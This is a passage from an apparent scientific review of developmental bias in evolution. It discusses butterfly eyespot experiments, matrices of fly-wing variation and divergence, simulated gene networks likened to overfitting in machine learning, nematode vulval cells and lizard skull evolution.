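Comparing species tests the bias over a much longer time. In *A release from developmental bias accelerates morphological diversification in butterfly eyespots*, Brattström, Aduse-Poku and colleagues (2020) measured the two main forewing spots in 1,249 males from 288 taxa (roughly, species) of Mycalesina, the group of ten genera that includes *Bicyclus*. They found no strong limit on how far the two spots could differ in size. The two spots' colour composition, however, was tightly correlated in nearly all of the group, as expected from the selection experiment.

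The exception was *Heteropsis*, a genus from Madagascar. In most of its species, the rear spot has a much wider yellow, gold or orange ring than the front one. Using an evolutionary tree, Brattström and colleagues estimated that the match between the two spots began to change faster early in the history of *Heteropsis* and kept changing fast. They argue that a switch to a new fixed ratio between the spots would have produced one burst of change and then little more.

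They then asked what had changed in development. In 473 pupae of *Heteropsis iboina*, they transplanted the focus of the rear spot to one of five places further forward on the wing. If the rear focus gave off an unusual signal, it should have produced a wide yellow ring wherever they put it. Near the front of the wing it produced a narrow one. When the new spot was large enough to spread backwards across a particular vein, the yellow widened sharply behind the vein. So the signal was the same, but the tissue behind the vein responded to it differently. Other Mycalesina seem to have a single response threshold across the wing, which in *H. iboina* had split into two, one on each side of the vein.

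This is close to the test of altering the generator and seeing whether new forms appear, except that the alteration evolved naturally and selection could change too. *Heteropsis* butterflies rapidly open and close their wings when they land, which exposes the spots and may startle predators. In the other genera, the spots mainly deflect attacks. Brattström and colleagues think that the new development and the new behaviour together helped the genus diversify, but nobody knows which came first. Selection may also have helped keep colours matched in the other nine genera, but it would have had to leave sizes free to differ. The breeding experiment gives an independent reason to think that development was involved.

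Brattström and colleagues conclude that this was a bias and not a strict constraint, since a lineage escaped from it. But as long as the whole wing has a single threshold, two spots of the same size might never differ in colour except by accident. Over millions of years, the threshold itself can change, allowing them to differ. The same butterflies could be under a strict constraint over ten generations but not over ten million years, so any claim that a form is impossible should include a time scale.

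The results for the direction claim are mixed. Neither experiment measured how often new mutations produce mismatched spots, and the correlations in the stock are only a rough guide to this. Brattström and colleagues found a little evidence in abnormal males with far too much yellow, which resembled a known mutation called *Goldeneye*. The excess affected all of a butterfly's spots equally. Variation within one species was a good guide to how most of its relatives differ in colour, though not to which of them would become blacker and which more golden. It was a poor guide to differences in size. Species have diverged freely in the relative sizes of the two spots, even though the sizes were at least as tightly correlated in the stock as the colours.

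### Salazar-Ciudad's rereading

Salazar-Ciudad uses the 2002 size experiment as an example of how talk of constraints misleads. He says the researchers concluded from the response to selection that there were no developmental constraints, and that population genetics and natural selection alone could explain the form of the wing. He answers that the spots could grow or shrink only because their development changed, so development is part of the explanation for the response. He is right about this, but he overstates the researchers' conclusion, which gave selection the dominant role and not the only one.

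His rereading does not change any prediction about the size experiment. Any trait that responds to selection must have variants that development can produce, so the same remark would apply if the spots had moved apart half as fast or if the experiment had selected on a different trait. Useful predictions come from knowing how eyespots form. If signals are local and thresholds are shared, sizes should separate more easily than colours, and a species with mismatched colours should have regional thresholds. The *Heteropsis* grafts could have contradicted these predictions but did not. But a biologist who called the shared threshold a constraint would have expected the same results.

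The rereading is more useful as a warning not to infer that development hardly matters just because selection worked. Salazar-Ciudad does not discuss the colour experiment, which would have illustrated this better than the size experiment does. Both experiments used the same stock and similar selection. Someone who saw only the size result might have concluded that selection can change an eyespot in any way, and would have been wrong about its colour.

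## Fly wings: variation in one species and 185 million years of evolution

Unlike with butterfly eyespots, biologists have measured the effects of new mutations, the effects of random accidents of development and the differences between species at the same points on fly wings. These points vary most within one species in largely the same directions in which hundreds of species have diverged. Fly wings have evolved extremely slowly, which makes this match much harder to explain, even though it looks like good evidence that development steers evolution.

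### Four tables of variation

A fly's wing is a thin membrane with a few veins. In *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017) located 12 points where veins meet on more than 50,000 wings, nearly all from fruit flies of the family Drosophilidae. They shifted, turned and rescaled the wings until the points matched as closely as possible. This left overall size and 20 independent ways shape can differ. A direction in this space of shapes is a pattern of change in the points' positions, such as the two crossveins moving closer together.

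Houle and colleagues put the variation into three tables, each laid out like **G** in Lande's equation. **M** holds the variance that new mutations add each generation, which they estimated from inbred lines of *Drosophila melanogaster* that had accumulated mutations. They estimated **G** itself by comparing relatives in one population from Florida. **R** holds the variance that builds up among lineages per million years. To estimate it, they measured more than 100 species and used an evolutionary tree to work out how long each had been evolving separately.

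The fourth table, **D**, covers developmental noise. A fly's left and right wings have the same genes and grow in the same surroundings, so random differences between them come from accidents of growth. *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution* (Rohner and Berger, 2023) measured both wings of 87 males of *Sepsis punctum*, a black scavenger fly. It measured every wing twice to separate real differences from measurement error, and subtracted any average difference between left and right. The remaining differences made up about 8% of the total variation in wing shape.

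One advantage of **D** over **M** is that it is not affected by some parts of the genome mutating more often than others. But flies do not inherit their parents' developmental accidents, so **D** is relevant to evolution only if mutations disturb the wing in much the same ways as accidents do, which they seem to. Saito, Tsuboi and Takahashi (2025), in *Conserved wing shape variation across biological scales unveils dialectical relationships*, measured left-right differences in *D. simulans* and compared them with **M** from *D. melanogaster*. **D** accounted for 83% of the differences in mutational variance between directions of shape change.

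To compare two tables, researchers choose a set of directions at right angles to one another and calculate how much variance each table has along each direction. For a direction **k**, a list of numbers with a total length of 1, the variance in **M** is **k**ᵀ**Mk**. They then fit a straight line to the logarithms:

log₁₀(**k**ᵀ**Rk**) = *a* + *b* log₁₀(**k**ᵀ**Mk**)

The earlier limb example shows what the slope *b* means. With variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, the variance is 1.8 in the direction "longer and wider" and 0.2 in the direction "longer and thinner", a ninefold difference. If *b* is 1, divergence among lineages also differs ninefold between the two directions. If *b* is 0.5, it differs threefold, and if *b* is 0, mutation does not predict divergence. R squared, which is unrelated to the table **R**, measures how closely the directions follow the line.

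### A close match at a very slow pace

Houle and colleagues compared **R** with **M** along 18 directions and found a slope of 1.02 and an R squared of 0.92. Over some 40 million years, directions with ten times the mutational variance had about ten times the divergence. The match was looser when they measured mutations in flies carrying only one copy of each mutation (a slope of 0.78 and an R squared of 0.67), but estimates from those flies were reliable in only eight directions.

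Wings evolved surprisingly slowly. Assuming ten generations a year, they diverged at less than one ten-thousandth of the rate that drift alone would produce. A million years of evolution, or about ten million generations, created only as much variance among lineages as mutation adds in 187 generations. The average change per million years was 0.7 standard deviations of the heritable variation within a population, whereas breeders can shift wing shape by several standard deviations in tens of generations.

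Close relatives also have similar wings, and the evolutionary tree explains 90% of the variation among species. A good explanation therefore has to account for slow divergence, a slope near 1 and a strong resemblance between related species. Houle and colleagues listed what nine models of evolution predict for each of these patterns. In most of the models, each species has an optimum wing shape that changes over time.

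| Model | Rate of divergence | Slope on mutation | Resemblance among relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alone | High | 1 | High |
| Directional selection that fluctuates | High | 2 | High |
| Selection in a different direction for each species | Very high | 2 | Intermediate |
| Optimum wanders without limit, slowly | Low | About 0 | High |
| Optimum wanders without limit, fast | Very high | About 0 | High |
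| Optimum jumps about at random | Low | 0 | None |
| Optimum wanders around a fixed centre, slowly | Low | About 0 | Intermediate |
| Optimum wanders around a fixed centre, at medium speed | Low | 0 to 1 | Low |
| Optimum wanders around a fixed centre, fast | Low | About 0 | About none |
| **Observed in fly wings** | **Low** | **About 1** | **High** |

Under drift, each lineage accumulates whatever mutations happen to spread, so divergence is proportional to the supply of mutations. Under directional selection, populations evolve three times as far in a direction with three times the genetic variance. Divergence is measured as a variance, which scales with the square of distance, so it is nine times as great and the slope is 2. Both kinds of model also predict fast change.

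When the optimum moves, a population with enough variation to keep up follows it, and mutation makes little difference to where the population ends up. The slope rises above zero only if populations lag behind the optimum in the directions where they vary less. In the one model where this happens, the optimum keeps returning to a fixed centre, and species soon lose the resemblance they inherited from their ancestors.

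No row matches the observations. The drift model comes closest in that it fails only on the rate, but the rate it predicts is more than 10,000 times too high. By the test described earlier, a rate so far below drift suggests that a shortage of mutations did not limit wing evolution, so the match between **M** and **R** supports the constraint claim less than it first appears to. With so much variation unused, it is unclear why wings should have evolved more slowly in directions with somewhat less of it.

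### The dispute over the slope

The slope of 1 was partly a product of the method. Houle and colleagues had scaled **M** and **R** to the same size, averaged them, and taken their directions from the average, in order of decreasing variance. Directions early in that order tend to have high variance in both tables, and later ones tend to have low variance in both. Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Fly wing evolution explained by a neutral model with mutational pleiotropy*, simulated evolution along the same tree and found that this method gives a slope near 1 whatever the true slope is, and a correlation above 0.6 even when the true correlation is zero. When they took the directions from **M** alone, the slope for the real wings fell to 0.54.

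In *Fly wing evolutionary rate is a near-isometric function of mutational variation*, Houle, Bolstad and Hansen (2020) agreed that their method had been highly biased, but found that Jiang and Zhang's was biased too. They proposed taking the directions from a third table, estimated independently of the other two, and reported that this confirmed their original conclusions. Rohner and Berger have since used a third table in both of their studies. The match has held up, but exact proportionality is less certain. If the true slope is nearer 0.5, the model with an optimum that wanders around a centre at medium speed fits two of the three observations but still fails to match family resemblance.

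### From one family to forty-three

Sepsids and fruit flies last shared a common ancestor about 64 million years ago. Rohner and Berger found that noise in *S. punctum* accounted for 77% of the variation among directions in how far 36 kinds of sepsid had diverged. It accounted for 76% of the variation among directions in the **M** of *D. melanogaster*, but only 38% of the variation in how far fruit flies had diverged.

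They also suggest a reason for the pattern. The upper and lower surfaces of a wing begin to form separately, and the long veins on each have to line up when the surfaces meet, so their positions need tight control. The two crossveins form after the surfaces are in place, which may be why their positions vary more, mostly along the length of the wing.

In 2025, Rohner and Berger extended the comparison to more than 900 species in 43 families, including house flies and tsetse flies, whose lineages go back about 185 million years. They measured many of the wings from drawings in the scientific literature. For 19 species with both a drawing and a photograph, the two agreed almost perfectly. Divergence had a correlation of 0.89 with **M** from *D. melanogaster*, with a slope of 0.66, and a correlation of 0.87 with **D** from *S. punctum*, with a slope of 0.61. At a slope of 0.66, a hundredfold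 difference in mutational variance corresponds to about a twentyfold difference in divergence.

Rohner and Berger had to leave out species that have lost some of the veins, because they could not measure the missing points. Flies have lost veins many times, so the sample lacks some of the largest changes in fly wings. The studies also overlap, since the 2025 sample includes wings from both earlier studies and the only **M** in any of these comparisons comes from *D. melanogaster*. They are better seen as one result that has held over a widening range of species than as several independent confirmations.

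The larger sample allowed another test of the constraint claim. If variation is scarce in some directions, the fastest evolution should happen in the others. Rohner and Berger reconstructed the wing shapes of ancestors and worked out the direction of change along each branch of the tree. Branches that followed the main directions of **D** had not changed faster. The correlation was −0.23 for **D** and −0.15 for **M**, well below what simulated drift along the same directions produced. This result is weaker evidence than the slow overall rate, because reconstructed ancestors are uncertain and many reversals can go undetected along a long branch. Divergence was again far smaller than drift predicts, by a factor of around 10,000 in each of the ten directions studied, even assuming one generation a year, which is too few for most of these flies.

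The evidence also suggests that a shortage of variation matters less over short periods, when it should matter most. Rohner and Berger's earlier study compared wings from northern and southern populations of *S. punctum*. The wings differ mostly in how broad they are, probably because the populations adapted to different climates. The direction of this difference contained 14% of the developmental noise, compared with 5% for a random direction and 24% for the direction in which shape changes with size. The forelegs of Rohner's dung beetles also diverged in directions that noise did not predict, and they did so in only 80 to 100 generations.

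### Hidden harmful side effects

Houle and colleagues saw one way the constraint claim could still hold. Most mutations that alter the wing may also harm the fly in some other way, so that selection removes them regardless of their effect on the wing. Usable variation would then be scarce even though measured variation is plentiful. But to keep a slope of 1 while removing nearly all mutations, selection would have to remove about the same share in every direction of wing variation, which Houle and colleagues called implausible.

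Jiang and Zhang think that the harmless share of mutational variance is smaller in directions with more variance. Those directions probably involve more genes, and more genes mean more side effects. Suppose that mutation supplies 100 units of variance in one direction and 1 unit in another. If one unit in 10,000 is harmless in both, divergence will differ a hundredfold, and the slope is 1. If only one in 100,000 is harmless in the first direction, divergence will differ tenfold, and the slope is 0.5. Their simulations, in which wing shape had no effect on fitness, also produced slow divergence and strong family resemblance. The model accounts for all three observations if the lower slope is right.

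Breeding experiments give this idea some support. In *Complex constraints on allometry revealed by artificial selection on the wing of Drosophila melanogaster*, Bolstad and colleagues (2015) bred flies to change how the position of a wing vein varies with wing size. Within a year, they had moved this relationship beyond the range found in the whole genus *Drosophila*. When they stopped, natural selection quickly reversed the change. The flies therefore had the variation needed to change the relationship, but changing it had some harmful effect.

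Rohner and Berger looked for the harm directly and at first found none. They reared 71 genetic lines of *S. punctum*, each descended from a single pair, at nine temperatures, and recorded survival, speed of development, adult lifespan, body size and number of offspring. The flies lived in small vials where flight hardly mattered, so any link between wing shape and fitness would probably come from side effects. Some lines did better than others on several measures at once, which suggests that they carried fewer harmful mutations. But their wings were not distinctive, and lines with unusual wings did no worse.

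The negative result rules out little because, as Rohner and Berger acknowledge, the experiment could have missed subtle effects. With 71 lines, it could detect only fairly strong links, but a small disadvantage over millions of generations would be enough to keep wing shape from changing. The lines also showed no clear heritable differences in number of offspring, one of the measures most likely to reveal harm.

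A larger experiment did find selection. Brändén and De Lisle (2026), in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, placed individual *D. melanogaster* in vials with a mate and a rival of the same sex. The mate and the rival both carried a mutation for brown eyes, so the offspring's eye colour showed whether the tested fly or its rival was the parent. Among 1,806 flies with complete records, those with wings far from the average shape left fewer offspring. This selection was about ten times stronger in males than in females. Rohner and Berger had measured reproduction only in females, which may explain why they found no selection.

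Brändén and De Lisle think the harm comes from side effects rather than from the wings themselves. The population had lived in the laboratory for more than 500 generations, and flies in vials have little use for good flight. Flies with no crossveins also left as many offspring as others, though this evidence is weak because there were only 29 such flies and the estimate was very uncertain. Males also sing to females with their wings, so a disadvantage found mainly in males could involve the wings directly. Side effects are still the more likely explanation, but the experiment does not settle the question.

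The measured selection is strong enough to explain the slow pace of evolution, at least under some assumptions. Brändén and De Lisle calculated how far species should spread out if drift pushes them apart and this selection pulls them back towards a single optimum. The result matched the real spread for an effective population size (roughly, the number of breeding adults) of about 140, with an upper limit near 5,000, but some estimates for *D. melanogaster* exceed a million. The model also fails to explain the resemblance between related species. Selection would erase half of any difference in about 4,000 generations, or 400 years at ten generations a year, yet real wings still carry traces of splits that happened tens of millions of years ago.

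### Selection as a common cause

Rohner and Berger prefer the explanation that selection shaped both development and divergence, a possibility that evidence from nematode worms also did not rule out. If some changes in the wing harm flight more than others, selection could have made development resistant to the more harmful ones and also kept species from evolving them. **D**, **M** and **R** would then match even if neither **D** nor **M** influenced **R**. Biologists disagree about how easily selection can reshape development in this way, a question that simulated gene networks help to explore.

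The relationship between a wing's shape and its size is the best candidate for such selection. Rohner and Berger found that shape changes with size in similar ways within *S. punctum* and across 127 species, and that this direction of change accounts for an unusually large share of the variation in both **D** and **R**. But when they removed the effect of size from the species differences, the correlations fell only slightly, to 0.82 with **M** and 0.79 with **D**. Selection on this relationship can therefore explain only part of the match.

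Saito and colleagues also make a more general argument that long-term evolution shaped development and not the other way round. If development directs evolution, its influence should pass from noise and mutation to variation within a population, then to differences between populations, and then to differences between species. Each step should weaken the correlation, but they found the opposite. Noise in *D. simulans* accounted for 85% of the differences in divergence across 112 species, while genetic variation accounted for only 58% of the differences in divergence among populations of *D. simulans*.

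This does not follow, because Saito and colleagues estimated noise from 7,654 wing measurements but genetic variation from only 33 lines and population differences from only 11 populations. Small samples make the tables less precise, which weakens the correlations between them. They acknowledge that this contributed to the result. There is also reason to expect their pattern if development is the cause. Genetic variation in a population fluctuates with drift and recent selection, while divergence over 40 million years averages out many such fluctuations. If development sets the stable pattern around which genetic variation fluctuates, a good measure of development could predict the long-term average better than it predicts any single step.

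Brändén and De Lisle's results count against selection as a common cause. If selection had shaped development, it should be weakest in the directions where wings vary most, because changes in those directions would have little effect on fitness. They did not find weaker selection in those directions, and think development itself is more likely to be the main reason some directions stay more variable than others. They studied only one laboratory population, though, so their results are limited evidence about the selection that ancestral flies experienced.

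### Inferring cause from a match

*Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (Cai, 2026) shows that little can be concluded from the match alone. Cai simulated populations whose mutations followed the measured **M** and in which selection acted only on wing size. Shape still diverged in the directions of **M**, because mutations that affect size also affect shape. Strong selection on size slowed the divergence of shape about a hundredfold, well short of ten-thousandfold. Real flies carry unusually little genetic variation in wing size relative to the amount that mutation supplies, as expected if selection on size is strong.

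The same match appeared when selection acted on an aspect of shape instead, and Cai notes that drift without selection would also produce it. A close correlation between **M** and **R** is therefore compatible with selection on size, selection on shape, side effects elsewhere in the body, or with no selection.

These explanations differ on the role of development. In Cai's model and in Jiang and Zhang's, mutation supplies more variation in some directions than in others. Selection slows evolution in every direction, but the unequal supply still determines the directions in which species diverge. Development therefore directs evolution in these models, even though variation is not scarce. If selection instead shapes both the variation within species and the divergence between them, changing how wings develop would change the variation but not, in the long run, the directions of divergence.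 Both kinds of explanation predict the correlations seen today, and adding more species will not distinguish them.

These results support the predictive form of the direction claim. Someone who had measured only the left and right wings of 87 male *S. punctum* could make a good guess at the directions in which flies have diverged over 185 million years. They could estimate how far species spread along each direction, but not which way any of them went, such as whether a crossvein had moved towards the tip of the wing or towards the base.

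Testing whether developmental bias caused the pattern of divergence requires lineages in which development and selection favor different changes. A fly counterpart to the *Heteropsis* butterflies would be a group of species whose pattern of developmental noise had changed while selection on their wings stayed much the same. Development would better explain their divergence if it followed the new pattern, and selection would if it followed the old one.

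## Gene networks: how past selection can shape later variation

The match between variation and divergence in fly wings could mean that development steered evolution or that selection had shaped development. In a 2018 review, Uller and four co-authors argued that bias and selection affect each other, so they are not rival explanations. Selection changes how genes regulate one another, which affects the variants that later mutations produce, and selection then acts on those variants. Bias is therefore partly a product of earlier evolution. The co-authors included Brakefield, whose group bred the butterflies, and Richard Watson, who has studied the idea in simulations.

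A gene regulatory network is the set of influences by which genes switch one another on or off. One mutation may alter several traits, and the network's structure determines which ones. Uller gives the example of an environment where low pH and high temperature tend to occur together. Selection there favours animals that cope with both, so the gene interactions behind the two sets of traits become linked, and random mutations then tend to change both sets at once. This helps if the next warm spell also makes the water more acidic. In Uller's view, catastrophes are harder to adapt to because development does not easily produce anything distinctively new.

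*Synthetic circuits reveal how mechanisms of gene regulatory networks constrain evolution* describes two artificial gene networks in *E. coli* that produce the same stripe of gene activity by different mechanisms. Mutations in the two networks produced different new patterns, which shows that a network's wiring can affect which variants arise. Selection for the stripe alone would favour neither network, but later selection would have different variants to act on depending on which network was present.

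Uller, Milocco and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty years on from Developmental Plasticity and Evolution*, list three effects such a bias can have on a population under selection. It can prevent the population from reaching the fittest form (the constraint claim), change how fast the population approaches that form, and, if several forms are fit, help determine which one evolves (the direction claim). They add that the environment also affects development, so forms that are nearly impossible to evolve in one environment may become common in another.

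### A simulated gene network

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) simulated organisms with 16 traits, each the activity of one gene. The list *G* contains the genes' activities in the embryo, and the table *B* contains how strongly each gene raises or lowers the activity of the others. During development, the genes adjust one another's activity through *B*, which turns the embryo's pattern into an adult pattern, *P*. Selection acts only on the adult.

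Each environment has a target pattern, *S*, with a value of +1 or −1 for each trait. An organism's fitness is

*f* = ½(1 + *P*·*S*/16) − λ*c*

where *P*·*S* is the sum of the products of *P* and *S*, trait by trait. If every gene ends up at +1 or −1, the first term is just the share of traits that match the target. An adult with 12 matches and 4 mismatches has a sum of 8 and scores 0.75. The second term is a cost of gene interactions, which the basic runs left out.

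In every target, the traits form four blocks of four, which Kouvaris and colleagues drew as parts of an insect, such as antennae and forewings. Each block has two useful states. For the forewings, + + − − stands for a pair of wings and − − + + for none. Four blocks with two states each give 16 combinations. Kouvaris and colleagues set aside the exact opposite of each pattern, which left a class of eight. They exposed the organisms to only three of these, one after another.

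A single genotype represented the whole population. Whenever a random mutation made it fitter in the current environment, the mutant replaced it. The largest possible change to an interaction in *B* was nearly 4,000 times smaller than the largest change to a starting activity in *G*. The population could therefore adapt to each new environment by changing *G*, while *B* changed slowly over many environments.

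Any two traits in the same block have the same relation in every useful pattern. For example, the first two forewing genes are either both + or both −. An interaction in which each gene pushes the other towards its own sign improves the adult in every environment, so selection keeps strengthening it. Traits in different blocks have no fixed relation. An interaction that ties wings to antennae helps in environments that favour both or neither, but harms the adult when only one is favoured, so selection removes much of what it built up in the previous environment.

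But the effects of three environments cannot cancel out exactly. If two blocks go together in two environments and not in the third, the net pressure to link them is a third of the pressure within a block. The network will then acquire a weak link between wings and antennae that reflects only which three environments the population happened to encounter.

To see what the evolved networks tended to produce, Kouvaris and colleagues kept *B* fixed, generated 5,000 random embryos and let them develop without selection. At the start of evolution, all patterns had been equally likely. After 24 million generations, how likely each pattern was depended heavily on how often the environment had changed.

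| Generations between changes | What random embryos developed into |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise pattern that matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and, less often, three patterns that selection had never favoured |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target only |

When the environment changed every two generations, the network settled on the most common state of each block across the targets. When it changed very rarely, the interactions became so strongly adapted to the first target that later environments could not undo them. Only intermediate rates produced a network that could make all three targets and new combinations of their parts.

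### Overfitting to past environments

Producing the three new patterns is an example of what machine-learning researchers call generalisation, a correct response to cases outside the training examples. A model overfits when it matches accidental features of its examples and so does worse on new cases. Kouvaris and colleagues treated the three environments as training examples and all eight as the test. When the environment changed every 20,000 generations, the network's output at first improved on both sets. It then kept improving on the three but got worse on the eight, as happens in an overfitted model. This happened because the weak links between blocks made the three familiar combinations more likely and most of the others less likely.

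If the parallel holds, the standard remedies for overfitting should work here too. One is to add random noise to the training examples, so Kouvaris and colleagues added noise to the targets, which delayed the overfitting but did not prevent it. Another is to penalise large parameters, so they penalised each interaction in proportion to the square of its strength. The network then stayed near its best performance on the eight targets, though it still produced the three familiar ones too often.

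A penalty proportional to the absolute size of each interaction worked much better. The squared penalty falls quickly as an interaction shrinks, so weak interactions survive. The absolute penalty puts the same pressure on weak and strong interactions, which eliminates any whose benefit is too small to outweigh it. Interactions within blocks bring a larger benefit than accidental ones between blocks, so a penalty of the right strength removes only the accidental ones. With this penalty, the evolved network produced all eight patterns in the class, including one that the other networks could not make.

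Kouvaris and colleagues also tested whether such a network helps a population adapt. They kept *B* fixed again and let *G* evolve towards each of the eight targets for up to 2,500 generations, with 1,000 runs per target. Populations reached the targets sooner if their networks had evolved with noise or a cost than if they had evolved with neither, and the networks with the absolute cost gave a clear further improvement. Without that cost, there was one target that populations never reached, so past selection had created a strict constraint, at least while the interactions stayed the same.

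Even the best network's output had narrowed from 16 independent traits to four independent blocks, which reduced the number of possible patterns from 65,536 to 16. It would probably be very hard for this network to adapt to an environment that favoured + − + − in the forewing block, whereas the unevolved network produced that state as readily as any other. In Arthur's terms, the same interactions act as a drive towards new combinations of old parts and a constraint against new parts.

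The absolute cost also suits this problem because the four blocks vary independently. If wings and antennae had to match, a cost that removed the link between them would do harm. A cost strength of 0.22 gave perfect generalisation, but at 0.4 the networks learned nothing useful from their environments.

Kouvaris and colleagues conclude that evolving and learning systems follow the same principles. Their results support this for the model, but Watson had already shown that selection changes the interactions in such a network in the same way that learning changes a simple neural network, so it is not very surprising that the same remedies work in both. Whether real gene networks are enough like the simulated one, and whether real environments change at a suitable rate, are separate questions.

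Other models suggest that the result does not depend on every detail of this model. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) had already evolved folded RNA molecules and logic circuits in environments that combined the same subgoals in different ways. The molecules and circuits adapted quickly to new combinations of the subgoals.

Selection can also favour simplicity when complexity does not directly reduce fitness. Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, simulated competition between organisms that respond to environmental cues by simple or complicated rules. The fittest organism in any one generation usually had one of the most complicated rules, but that rule fitted chance events in that generation and did worse in the next, so a different organism was fittest each time. In the long run, the winners had rules about as complicated as the environment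 required. The model has no mutation, so it concerns which existing organisms spread, not which variants development produces.

### Selection without foresight

Selection cannot favour a network for its future usefulness, and the simulation does not require it to. Each mutation survived only if it raised fitness in the current environment. Since a single genotype represented the whole population, lineages with a helpful bias also had no chance to outcompete others. The network became useful in new environments because the relations between traits that had raised fitness in several old environments also held in the new ones. This usefulness is a by-product of selection for current fitness, and it depends on past and future environments sharing some structure.

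This answers the objection, but it also means that nothing protects the useful bias. In the runs without noise or costs, the same selection first improved the network's output for new environments and later made it worse. More generally, Kouvaris and colleagues acknowledge that when selection can affect how much a trait varies, it nearly always reduces the variation, because an organism that reliably produces the currently favoured form leaves more offspring.

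Biologists also disagree about how much selection aligns the effects of mutations with the changes it favours. Stansfield and Parsons cite theoretical models in which this happens, while Rohner and Berger call the role of selection in the evolution of bias "highly controversial". The question is hard to settle partly because most simulations have used a single pair of environments, so a result may depend on which pair the researchers chose.

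Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025), in *The variability of evolvability*, repeated the experiment with 105 pairs of targets. Their simulated organisms were rows of cells, each with a gene network that responded to its own state and to its neighbours. The activity of one gene along the row and over time formed a two-dimensional pattern, and fitness depended on how well this pattern matched a target. The two targets in a pair shared structure because they came from the same simple rule applied to different starting rows. Selection alternated between the two targets.

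For some pairs of target patterns, the networks evolved so that a few mutations could turn one pattern into the other, as earlier studies had reported. For other pairs, a single network evolved to produce both patterns, depending on the starting row. These populations had found something common to the two environments and no longer needed mutations to switch between them. So a changing environment need not bias mutations towards useful forms, even when its states are closely related.

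A changing environment did not always help populations find better solutions. For a pair of targets based on one rule, many mutations that were harmful in the first environment would have been beneficial in the second, so populations adapted quickly after the switch. For a pair based on another rule, most mutations in populations that had adapted perfectly to the first environment made no difference in the second, which left those populations less able to adapt than random networks. Petak and colleagues looked for features of the targets that would predict which outcome would occur, such as how much the two patterns overlapped, but found none.

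Across the 105 pairs, average fitness consistently rose and mutations consistently did less damage. Petak and colleagues suggest that changing environments lead populations to broad regions of high fitness, where small changes reduce fitness only slightly. The more general tendency is therefore towards robustness, though populations may also develop a bias towards forms that will be useful later.

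Where a useful bias does evolve, a critic could instead object that if earlier selection produced the bias, selection still explains the direction of evolution, only with a delay. Uller and colleagues reply that past selection does not fully determine how development will respond to a new disturbance. For example, selection for the stripe could have produced either of the two bacterial networks, which would have led to different variants. Similarly, selection built the accidental links in Kouvaris and colleagues' networks, but no environment had ever favoured the inability to make the missing pattern. Predicting the next step would therefore require knowing the network as well as the past environments.

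### Six cells in nematode worms

Real species provide good evidence that developmental bias can change over time. The best evidence comes from six cells that Braendle and colleagues examined in *Caenorhabditis* worms. These cells lie in a row along the worm's underside and are named P3.p to P8.p, from front to back. The middle three, P5.p to P7.p, normally form the vulva, the opening through which the worm lays eggs. The other three can replace them if they are missing, but otherwise join the skin, usually after dividing once. P3.p is the least predictable. In the standard laboratory strain of *C. elegans*, it divides in about half the worms and joins the skin without dividing in the rest.

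P3.p is also the cell whose behaviour has changed most in the evolution of *Caenorhabditis*. *A broad mutational target explains a fast rate of phenotypic evolution* attributes this to the large number of places in the genome where a mutation can affect P3.p. In *Oscheius*, another group of nematodes, the cells that vary most among species are instead P4.p and P8.p, according to *The role of developmental genetic architecture in shaping evolutionary trends*, a project summary from the French research funding agency ANR.

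Earlier evidence suggested that mutations also affect the two groups differently. *Necessity and Contingency in Developmental Genetic Screens* describes a search for vulva mutants in *Oscheius tipulae* about twenty years earlier, which found a different range of abnormalities from those known in *C. elegans*. Such a search finds individual mutants with visible defects but does not measure how often random mutations affect each cell.

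Picao-Osorio, Bouleau and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of developmental bias explains divergent patterns of phenotypic evolution*, made that measurement for all six cells in both groups. Within each group, the cells' sensitivity to mutation was enough to explain how much their behaviour had changed during evolution. The difference between the groups could come from a simple shift in how the cells respond to Wnt, a signal that many animal embryos use to control what cells become.

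Suppose that a cell never divides when the signal is below 4, always divides when it is above 6, and has a chance of dividing that rises steadily in between. A mutation that weakens the signal by a tenth takes one cell from 5 to 4.5, which halves its chance of dividing from 50% to 25%. It takes another cell from 9 to 8.1, and that cell still always divides. The mutation therefore affects only cells on the steep part of the curve relating signal to chance of dividing. If the signal or the response shifts so that other cells fall on the steep part, those cells become the variable ones, even if the kinds of mutation stay the same. P3.p in the laboratory strain of *C. elegans*, which divides about half the time, behaves like a cell near the middle of such a curve.

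This is close to the comparison the fly-wing studies lacked, because the bias differs between two groups and the pattern of evolution differs with it. As with the fly wings, selection could still cause both differences, if it tolerates changes in different cells in the two groups. But the cells that vary most are not the ones that normally build the vulva, so selection on their behaviour may be weak in both groups. Picao-Osorio and colleagues also describe a specific mechanism that would produce the difference without a change in selection.

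The worms provide much less support for the idea that bias comes to match what selection favours. Nobody has shown that selection caused the shift along the Wnt curve, or that the shift made useful variants more common. The shift might have happened by chance, or as a side effect of selection on something else that Wnt controls. Braendle and colleagues found that the arrangement of these cells deteriorated about twice as fast in *C. briggsae* as in *C. elegans* when mutations accumulated. So sensitivity to mutation can differ even between close relatives, for reasons that may have nothing to do with future usefulness.

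### Lizard skulls

A bias may also help a population at first but later hold back its descendants. Horta-Lacueva, Uller and colleagues (2026) propose in *Neural crest cell biology shapes lizard skull evolution across evolutionary time scales* that this happened in lacertids, the family that includes the common wall lizard. Some bones of a lizard's skull develop from a tissue called mesoderm, and others from neural crest cells, which move through the embryo and also produce pigment, nerve and hormone-producing cells. A mutation that affects neural crest cells might therefore change the face, skin colour and behaviour together.

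In parts of Italy, wall lizards have evolved stronger colours, larger heads and more aggressive behaviour, probably because males with these traits win more fights. Horta-Lacueva and colleagues scanned the skulls of 62 males and compared populations with and without the traits. The skull bones that form from neural crest cells differed clearly in shape between the two extremes, while the difference in the bones that form from mesoderm was not statistically significant. Across 174 species and major lineages of lacertids, however, the neural crest bones had evolved about 36% more slowly than the mesoderm bones, and their shapes were less diverse.

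The limb example shows how one bias could have both effects if we replace limb length and width with head shape and colour and keep the covariance at 0.8. If selection favours a change in head shape and a change in colour equally, head shape changes by 1.8 units. If selection favours the change in head shape just as strongly but keeps colour the same, head shape changes by only 0.36 units, because keeping colour the same requires selection of strength 0.8 against the colour change, which reduces the change in head shape by 0.64. Competition between males might create the first situation. A change in diet might create the second, in which case evolution would mostly alter the bones that can change without affecting colour or behaviour.

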